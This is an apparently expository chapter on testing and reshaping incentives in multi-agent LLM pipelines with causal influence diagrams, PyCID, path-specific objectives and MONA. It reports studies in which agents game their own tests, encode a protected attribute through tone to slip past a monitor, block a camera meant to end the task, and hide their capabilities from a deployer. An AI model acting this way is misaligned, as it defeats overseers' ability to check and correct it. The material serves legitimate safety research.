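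## Testing the predicted incentives on a running pipeline

A trained subagent may not wait for a stop signal even when a diagram predicts that it will. A pipeline is easier to experiment on than most multi-agent systems, because developers can save a run, change one message and continue from there. They can turn each of the four measures into an experiment.

| Measure | What the developer changes | What adapts | What to compare |
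|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | The report, swapped for one written for a different brief | Nothing | Payoff |
| Response incentive | The signal | Nothing | Decision |
| Value of information | A component's inputs | That component | Payoff |
| Value of control | The subagent's rule, swapped for the best available one | The orchestrator | Payoff |

These tests give fixed-partner values. For re-solved values, developers would have to retrain every component.

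### Replaying a report and switching a signal

To test whether an orchestrator has a control incentive on a subagent's report, a developer saves a run just before the brief goes out. The developer then gives the subagent a different brief that the orchestrator could have written, and the subagent produces a new report. Next, the developer restores the original brief, inserts the new report and runs everything after it. The developer compares the average payoff from these runs with the average from replays that use fresh reports on the original brief. If the averages differ, the brief affects the payoff through the report.

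The tester has to restore the original brief because other components may read it. If the new brief were left in place and a checker compared the final answer with it, the result would combine the checker's reaction to the new brief with the effect of the report.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses a similar operation to measure how much each message contributed to a team's result. Its method, C3, resets a run to any point, replaces one message and reruns everything downstream, so the only uncertainty left is sampling noise. A test for a control incentive should replace the report, because replacing the brief would also pick up effects that bypass the report.

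The definition requires an effect under every optimal policy, so the incentive is absent if the orchestrator's policy is optimal and no alternative brief changes the payoff. A change in payoff is weaker evidence that the incentive is present, because another optimal policy might not rely on the report.

To test for a response incentive, the developer switches the signal itself and lets the other components pass it on. Sampling alone will change some decisions, so the test also needs repeat runs with the signal unchanged. If the subagent carries on when the stop signal comes on, the developer can give it the word "stop" directly. If it then stops, the message wasn't reaching it before; otherwise, it has no working response to the message.

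The test also requires measuring the payoff, which a language model that reads only the transcript may be unable to do. Chen and colleagues consider two environments in which a pipeline produces identical text, but lessons that help in one do harm in the other. They prove that no filter based only on the text can reduce errors in both. A judge grading replays has the same problem if success depends on something outside the transcript, such as whether a database edit went through.

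### Changing inputs and output rules

An input's value of information is the difference in performance between the best policy with the input and the best policy without it. Deleting the input and measuring how far performance falls doesn't measure this, because the component is still following a policy that it learned with the input present.

In case B, the subagent copies the brief and is always right. Suppose it writes "true" whenever the brief is blank. Since 30% of claims are true, deleting the brief cuts the subagent's accuracy from 100% to 30%, so the brief appears to be worth 0.7. It is worth only 0.3, because a subagent retrained without the brief would write "false" every time and be right 70% of the time.

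If the original policy was optimal, deletion without retraining can only overstate the value. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the payoff of the old policy once the input has gone. The old policy is one of those still available, so $v_{\text{old}} \le \mathcal{V}_{\text{without}}$ and

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \mathcal{V}_{\text{with}} - \mathcal{V}_{\text{without}}.$$

Adding an input without retraining has the opposite bias. In case C, a subagent that always writes "false" would keep doing so even after developers showed it the truth, so the measured gain would be 0 instead of 0.3.

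If the components' policies come from their prompts, rewriting the prompts can replace retraining. Either way, both versions need the same amount of optimisation, since otherwise the extra optimisation alone may produce the gain.

When measuring value of control, the rule that replaces the subagent's own may use only what the subagent can see. Inserting the correct answer as the report violates this restriction. In the earlier example, where the subagent misreads 10% of briefs and currently ignores them all, it would give a value of control of 0.3 instead of 0.2. A fairer test trains a replacement subagent on the orchestrator's reward, with the original subagent's inputs, and then re-optimises the orchestrator.

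### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a pipeline succeeds 90% of the time with an input and 80% without it. A developer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196,$$

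or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Halving the gap, to 85% against 90%, raises the number to about 680.

Running the same tasks in both versions can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If every task that succeeds in the worse version also succeeds in the better one, about 80 tasks are enough.

A test can't show that an incentive is exactly zero. If both versions succeed in 180 of 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Also, 200 runs of one retrained subagent measure only that subagent's performance. Another round of training might produce a better or worse one, so tests of value of information and value of control need several training runs for each version.

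### What PyCID computes

Before running any of this, an analyst needs predictions to test. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that applies the graphical tests for all four measures to a diagram with one decision. If the diagram also includes numbers, the library finds the optimal policy, computes expected utility under chosen interventions and calculates the value of information. For games, it finds Nash and subgame perfect equilibria, shows which decision rules depend on which others, and searches for the four reasoning patterns.

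PyCID doesn't compute the four incentive measures for a player in a game. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed this as a future extension, along with incentives in diagrams with several decisions and numerical versions of the response and control incentives. The current documentation, Causal Incentives' *PyCID*, still describes the incentive analysis as covering single-decision diagrams. It is for version 0.8.2, which dates from September 2023 according to GitPedia's automatically generated page, *Pycid*. Some code in the 2021 paper no longer runs, because version 0.8 replaced the commands for finding equilibria.

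PyCID can find the equilibria of the example pipeline, but the analyst has to manually build the single-agent diagram in which the subagent's policy is fixed. PyCID can then run its graphical tests on that diagram.

Testing the control incentive takes one more step. In case B with a true claim, the analyst works out that a brief of 0 would have produced a report of "false", then uses PyCID to compute the expected utility with the brief at 1 and the report forced to "false". To test for value of control, the analyst can list the possible pairs of rules for the brief and the report, and compare the best pair with the equilibrium.

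### Whether models act on their payoffs

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test some related predictions, but none of those described here directly measures any of the four quantities. The closest, a game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), tests whether a language model will pay for information that mainly helps someone else.

In the two-agent version, each agent chooses among options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can look up which one. Looking it up costs $k$ and means giving up a separate task worth 0.35. The agent that looked it up can then post a warning, and the team earns a bonus if both agents' final choices are right.

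One experiment replaces the partner with a script, so that the team gets its bonus exactly when the model under test makes the query. The bonus is worth 1 in total and the model gets a share $\alpha$, so querying pays if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each model, across nine query costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to querying at a share that was, on average, within 0.013 of the predicted one. It never queried when doing so would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always queried when doing so would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra queried in 0 of 405 decisions just below the threshold and 404 of 405 just above it.

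Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it said it accepted the loss to protect the other agent. For a model like this, a diagram that uses the stated payoff as the model's utility would be wrong even if its arrows were correct.

Another experiment lets both agents choose freely, and the merged and split models predict different behaviour. Each agent earns $0.65-k$ if both query and 0.35 if neither does. A merged agent would therefore query until $k$ reached 0.30. A separate player whose partner queries can earn 0.50 by doing its own task, because the partner's warning still protects it, so it should stop querying once $k$ passes 0.15.

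At $k=0.30$, Sol still queried 70.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 45.6%, which fits the merged model better. Fable had almost stopped by $k=0.15$, querying 5.6% of the time, despite its behaviour with the scripted partner. Each of these rates comes from only 45 episodes. The continued querying could reflect either a shared objective or concern for the other agent. Nobody had trained the models on these payoffs, so the experiments test whether a model acts on payoffs it can read, not what joint training would teach it.

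### Training that misses the assumed equilibrium

When components train together, one of them may stop contributing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this free-riding among five recurring failures and links it to rewards that give every component equal credit.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured each agent's influence in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. The agents share weights and receive a reward only for the final result. To measure how much a step mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards, the reasoning agent had much less and often returned blanks or summaries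 of the plan.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% when the prompt discouraged trivial replies. The first two scores differ by three problems and the last two by six, which is too few to show that laziness lowered accuracy. The influence measure is also not a control incentive, because it records changes in the next step's wording rather than in the payoff.

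The shared reward alone could allow this outcome, much as it allows case C. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the outcome to the training algorithm, which averages each run's signal over its turns. If a four-turn run and an eight-turn run earn the same reward, each turn of the shorter run gets about twice the weight, other things being equal, so training favours finishing quickly.

They claim that this also holds for runs with negative scores, but their inequality implies that the shorter run then gets the larger penalty, so their explanation is incomplete. They also report that removing the averaging reduces laziness without eliminating it. Still, the update rule added a preference that an analyst would have missed by writing down only "reward for a correct answer".

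One response to free-riding is counterfactual credit, which rewards an agent according to how the joint outcome compares with the outcome when that agent is removed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* on pairs where one agent thinks and the other solves. It often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets. Like deleting an input, removing the thinker shows only how much the solver relies on it at that point in training, not how well a solver trained to work alone would do.

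Even when training converges, it may not reach an exact equilibrium. In Chen and colleagues' model, a worker could still gain up to $2d\kappa$ by changing its output, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any worker has and $\kappa$ limits how much each interaction matters. If workers have at most two neighbours and $\kappa=0.05$, the possible gain is up to 0.2. An incentive worth less than this might never affect the worker's behaviour.

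### Channels missing from the graph

Malenfant's game also shows that an overlooked source of information can change a component's behaviour. In the main version, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, but the agents were not told this. Malenfant then ran GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt included this pattern, so the model no longer needed to query.

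With the prompt frozen, success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. An analyst whose diagram showed the query as the only path from the hidden fact to the decision would have predicted a positive value of information, and could not have found the mistake from the success rate alone.

Malenfant's alternative optimiser, CREDIT, trains on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no visible pattern reveals which option is unsafe. It credits a query by comparing complete runs with and without it. This is close to measuring the query's value of information, except that the policy isn't re-optimised to work without the query. With the resulting prompts, five models kept using queries whichever option was unsafe.

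Recording each stage separately also showed which component failed. Muse and Opus completed the whole sequence, but the open-weight models often failed to act on the warnings they received. A single score for the whole team could not have distinguished that failure from a failure to query or to post a warning.

Developers can look for missing arrows before they test any incentive. In the example pipeline, the subagent learns about the claim only through the brief, so the graph implies

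$$X \perp Y \mid M.$$

To check whether a subagent has information beyond its brief, a developer sends it the same brief for true claims and for false ones. If the reports differ by more than sampling noise would explain, the subagent is getting information about which claims are true from another source, perhaps shared memory or a file name.

### Components with different beliefs about the game

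A MAID assumes that all the players know which game they are in, but real components may not have information about each other's preferences. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an orchestrator whose subagents each have a hidden "persona", a set of preferences that determines how the subagent responds. The paper's method, HARP, keeps a probability for each possible persona of each subagent and updates it by Bayes' rule after every episode. An extended version, HARP+, also favours assignments whose results would help distinguish the personas.

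In one test, the orchestrator assigned three subagents their contributions to a common fund over 20 episodes. Each subagent had one of four personas, so HARP tracked 12 probabilities instead of one for each of the 64 combinations. With each of four language models, HARP+ lost less welfare on average than any other method that didn't know the personas in advance. In open-ended dialogue, however, the orchestrator updated its beliefs about the subagents but its score did not improve.

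The subagents in this study follow fixed personas and don't adapt to the orchestrator's policy. In a diagram they would be chance nodes with unknown rules, so the study provides little evidence about subagents that pursue their own rewards. It also leaves out what the subagents believe about the orchestrator.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) represents such beliefs by linking several MAIDs. Each MAID models one view of the situation, and extra nodes give the probability one player assigns to another player's using a particular MAID. The solution distinguishes a player's best response from what it actually plays, so the network can also describe a component that sometimes follows a habit instead of its best policy.

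The example has two baseball managers. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to order a special pitch that makes stealing riskier. Experts have advised Alice to steal and Bob to order the pitch. Each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will obey, but neither does. When Bob's team is ahead, Alice would steal with probability 0.8 in the ordinary equilibrium, but with these beliefs she never steals. Both managers are choosing as well as they can given what they believe, but a model that leaves out their mistaken beliefs would predict the wrong behaviour.

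*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops an assumption it attributes to the earlier networks, that all players' beliefs come from updating one common prior. An incomplete-information MAID contains a set of possible games, one of which is true. Each game specifies what every player believes about which game is true and about the other players' beliefs.

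In one example, a human is deciding whether to deploy an AI. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1, and it can show either high or low capabilities. It gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the AI's true capabilities and wants it to be honest, gaining 1 from deploying an honest AI and losing 5 from deploying a dishonest one. But the AI believes that the human can't see its true capabilities and that the human wants to deploy only weak systems.

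The AI therefore always shows low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. The human deploys it only when its capabilities really are low, so the AI receives an average payoff of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, compared with 1 if it had been honest. This pair of policies is not a Nash equilibrium of either the true game or the game the AI believes it is playing.

Nash equilibrium also works poorly in the combined model because it would allow the AI to expect random behaviour from the human, even though the AI thinks the human is rational. Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how many layers of belief each player has. They compute the best response at the deepest layer, treat it as fixed, and work back up to the real game. They leave applying the method to actual AI systems to future work.

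A replay could reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a highly capable AI has shown low capabilities and the human has refused to deploy it. If the developer changes the AI's answer to "high" and runs the human's decision again, the AI's payoff rises from −1 to 1. An optimal policy couldn't be improved this way, so the AI is either a poor optimiser or mistaken about the game. The developer can find out which by telling the AI what the human sees and wants, then checking whether it starts answering honestly.

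## Changing rewards and connections to remove an unwanted incentive

Correcting a component's mistaken beliefs doesn't help if its reward favours the wrong behaviour. Developers can instead change the component's reward, add or cut an information link, train the component against fixed copies of the others, or merge or separate components. Any of these changes can remove an incentive in one part of the pipeline and create one in another.

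### Four kinds of change to one pipeline

Case D is a good place to try these changes because its orchestrator has a bad reward, earning 1 whenever the subagent reports "true". The subagent, which is rewarded for accuracy, ignores the briefs and always reports "false".

The table covers all four measures. "Writer" means whoever writes the report, which after a merge is the merged agent. The results follow from the definitions, not from a published analysis.

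| Change | Orchestrator's control incentive on report | Orchestrator's value of control over report | Writer's value of observing truth | Writer's response incentive on truth | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 1 | 0.3 | no | 70% |
| Pay orchestrator for correct reports, subagent follows briefs | yes | 0 | 0 | yes | 100% |
| Pay orchestrator for correct reports, subagent ignores briefs | no | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | 70% |
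| Pay orchestrator for correct briefs | no | 0 | 0 | yes | 100% |
| Show subagent the truth | no | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes | 100% |
| Freeze a subagent that copies briefs | yes | 0 | not a player | not a player | 30% |
| Merge, keep orchestrator's reward | not applicable | not applicable | 0 | no | 30% |
| Merge, keep subagent's reward | not applicable | not applicable | 0.3 | yes | 100% |

Rewarding the orchestrator for correct reports ends the conflict, but the pipeline may still settle into an equilibrium where the briefs are ignored. Rewarding it for correct *briefs* works better here. The report no longer affects the orchestrator's reward, so the orchestrator has no incentive to control it, and honest briefs followed by honest reports become the only equilibrium. However, someone must be able to judge a brief before seeing its results.

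A new reward for one component may do little to change the incentives of the others. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue similarly that placing legal liability only on the orchestrator doesn't encourage anyone to improve the subagents.

Adding a link helped in the table because a subagent that sees the truth no longer needs the briefs. The orchestrator would still gain 0.7 by controlling the report, but it can't. Cutting a link usually lowers performance, so it can be better to change what the link carries. In the earlier hiring example, biased summaries led the ranker to respond to an applicant's group. If developers cut the ranker's access to the summaries, the response incentive disappears, but the ranker's best option is then to shortlist everyone, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. If developers instead make the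 summaries report only skill, the incentive also disappears, and the ranker is always right.

Freezing a partner removes any reason to change the partner's future policy. The control incentive remains, because the brief still affects the orchestrator's reward through the report. In the table, the subagent learned to copy briefs while they were honest and was then frozen. The orchestrator now writes 1 every time, and 70% of the reports are wrong. An adapting subagent would have stopped trusting the briefs. Freezing can also preserve a bad habit. If the frozen subagent ignores every brief, a shared-reward pipeline stays at 70%.

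Merging two components into one agent removes the message between them and any chance to distort it. The merged agent's incentives then depend on which reward it keeps. This applies only if developers merge the software itself, since redrawing two components as one in a diagram doesn't change their behaviour. Separating the components again restores the message and the incentives that come with it.

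### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Sometimes developers want to keep a reward but stop an agent from earning it by influencing a certain variable, such as a user's political beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

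Their method scores each action as if the delicate variable $Z$ had developed the way it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{path}}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}.$$

Under the new objective, the action $a$ can still affect the reward through every path that avoids $Z$, but no path runs from $a$ through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control $Z$. This objective reverses the counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, where the alternative action affects utility *only* through the variable in question.

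In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

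If the person is already in the river, though, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. The method removes the agent's incentive to cause the harm but doesn't stop it from benefiting once the harm has happened.

They also tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful, and stability is hard to prove.

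Developers also have to estimate what the default action would have led to. They can simulate a trusted policy, predict how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its starting value, as the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks does. The estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. For effects over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the right value, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

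### Holding the report at a neutral brief

The same idea can stop an orchestrator from steering a subagent. During training, the developers run the subagent twice, once on the real brief and once on a neutral one. They compute the orchestrator's reward from the real brief and the report that the subagent produced from the neutral brief.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an orchestrator receives a reward of 1 when a user accepts the subagent's answer, minus a penalty for writing the brief. It can write a leading brief, which asks for a convincing case, or a detailed brief, which names the right source to check.

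| Brief | Answer accepted | Answer correct | Cost of brief | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Leading | 90% | 50% | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 80% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Replacing ordinary training with the path-specific reward shifts the incentive from the leading brief to the neutral one, which raises correct answers from 50% to 60%. But it also removes the incentive to write the detailed brief, which would have raised them to 80%. The reward discourages helpful instruction along with steering because both work through the report.

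Making the detailed brief the default adds 0.2 to every path-specific reward, so the neutral brief still has the highest. A better option is to protect only part of the report. Suppose the developers hold the subagent's conclusion at its neutral value but add 0.1 to the reward if the real report cites the right source, which only the detailed brief achieves. The detailed brief then has the highest reward, at 0.65. This works as long as the orchestrator can't also use the brief to slant which sources count as right.

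The table also shows why stability matters. If the leading brief cost only 0.01, it would earn 0.59, and the orchestrator would choose it purely because of its low cost. The orchestrator would have no incentive to control the report, but half the answers would still be wrong.

In the original example pipeline, the brief affects the orchestrator's reward only through the report, so holding the report fixed means every brief earns the orchestrator the same reward. It then loses its control incentive, its value of control and any reason to respond to the truth. If the orchestrator stops writing informative briefs, a pipeline in case B does no better than one in case C.

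### Training each step without reward from later ones

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to use one step to make the next one's reward easier to get. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, trains each action only on its own step's reward:

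$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In the causal diagram for ordinary training, an action has directed paths to reward through all later states, so the agent has a control incentive on each of those states. Under MONA, the paths end at the current step's reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look good.

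Three experiments compared the two methods. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and then returned the input unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on independent tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on those tests, although both agents received the same feedback. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

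In the second experiment, which resembles a pipeline, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

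The ordinary agent beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance dropped sharply. MONA scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

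The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent can block the camera and push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the final rates for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time.

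### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so a coding agent could still hard-code the expected answers. It also doesn't rule out cheating over several steps, because the overseer might approve a preparatory action for some other reason. And the overseer won't approve an excellent plan that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

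Whether the incentive disappears depends heavily on the source of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the rewriter earned approval according to the result. The rewriter again learned to signal nationality through tone, because tone influenced the frozen model. This is direct evidence that training against a fixed partner doesn't remove the incentive to exploit that partner.

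The safest approval therefore doesn't depend on outcomes, but practical approval usually comes from a learned model. Heath tested several learned approvers in the camera task. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the pilot is too small to show whether learned approval would work with full training.

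All three of the original experiments trained one model across its own successive steps. A test with two separate agents, which bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected agents under ordinary training to collude by taking turns to win auctions at low prices. The agents tried this, but settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA. It is reasonable to infer from the diagrams that MONA can be applied to a pipeline of separate players, but there is little direct evidence so far.

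### Whether splitting a system makes it safer

Many developers divide a system into narrow components partly for safety. The graphical tests give this practice its best support, because they show that a system's structure can rule out an incentive, something a rule in a prompt can't guarantee. Suppose one component reads private emails and another posts online. If no directed path runs from the emails to the posting component, that component can't have a response incentive on the emails, whatever its reward is and however capable it becomes. If each component is also rewarded only for its own output, none has an incentive to control the others' work.

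However, a pipeline whose components never communicate isn't much use. Each message adds a path through which one player can manipulate, signal to or withhold information from another. Training the components on a shared objective can then undo their separation. The loan model's deciding step had no access to the original application, which should have kept nationality out of the decision. But the rewriting step was rewarded for the final decision, so it learned to send nationality anyway.

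That experiment used the same weights for both steps, which probably made a private code easier to learn. Separate weights would be only a partial defence, because the rewriter also learned to influence a frozen decision maker. MONA's reward kept nationality out. Both methods used the same two steps and cut the same link, but only the ordinary method passed reward from the decision back to the rewriting.

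Splitting a system into separate agents can also cause problems without joint training. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 12 tasks, once as a single agent and once as a team with assigned roles. Ten tasks asked for business proposals, based on cases where US regulators had taken action against companies. The other two asked for software that recommends news or decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

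With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap, which was 2.92 points on a 1-to-7 scale with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them found the same pattern.

The transcripts suggest that part of the cause was that subagents worked on small parts of the task and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple review steps did not eliminate the problem.

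This is strong evidence against assuming that a team of well-behaved agents will behave well, but weaker evidence against splitting in general. The teams differed from the single agents in roles and communication, while the case for splitting relies on restricted access and separate rewards. The researchers also chose tasks where business goals and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap.

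Studies of large populations of agents also give a reason to test the whole system. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found in simulations that pressure to conform can push individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, depending on how many agents take part. A pipeline with fixed roles works differently from a large population, so these results don't predict how a pipeline will behave.

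Splitting a system into components makes it safer when the split removes a path that the unwanted incentive depends on and the rewards give no component a reason to rebuild that path. The number of components is very weak evidence of safety.

### When a remedy moves the incentive

Giving every component the pipeline's reward is an obvious way to resolve conflict between them, but it also means that each component gains from influencing every later one. In a chain of four components with only local rewards, none has a control incentive on another's output. If they share a reward on the last output, the first component has a path to that reward through three later outputs, the second through two and the third through one. That makes six possible control incentives, and the same count for a chain of ten is 45.

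These incentives are harmless if the shared reward measures what the developers want. But suppose the shared reward is a reviewer's approval of the final answer. A search component can write a careful summary, which leads to approval 80% of the time, or an overconfident one, which does so 95% of the time. The component writes careful summaries if a separate judge gives it a reward of 1 for those and 0 for overconfident ones, but it writes overconfident summaries if it receives the shared reward. Sharing the reward therefore removes the conflict between components but gives the search component a reason to mislead the reviewer.

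Mixing the two rewards can help. If the judge's payment has weight $\alpha$ and the shared reward has weight $1-\alpha$, the careful summary is better when

$$\alpha + 0.8(1-\alpha) > 0.95(1-\alpha),$$

which holds for any $\alpha$ above about 0.13. The graph still admits a control incentive on the reviewer's verdict for every $\alpha$ below 1, and the model has one too. With enough weight on the judge's payment, however, the component no longer acts on it by exaggerating. A reviewer who looked only at the graph would reject a mixture that works, and one who looked only at today's numbers might not notice how little it would take to break it.

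### Checks for someone else's analysis

A reviewer can work through an incentive analysis in the following order. Mistakes in the early steps make the later ones meaningless.

1. Compare the graph with the logs of a complete run. Look for shared memory, file names, retries and random seeds that the analyst left out.
2. Ask which components were adapting, at what stage, and to what signal. Trace where that signal gets its own inputs. An "approval" score that depends on final outcomes belongs downstream of them.
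3. For each claim, find the player, the variable and the measure. "The pipeline has an incentive" isn't specific enough to check.
4. Check that any theorem fits the model, and that the analyst hasn't taken a successful graphical test as proof that the incentive is present.
5. Find out whether the partners can react, and whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.
6. After a proposed change, recompute the measures for *every* component, and ask what useful behaviour depended on the incentive that the change removes.
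7. Ask for a test on the running system that could have proved the analysis wrong, such as a replay with a substituted report, and repeat it after further training.
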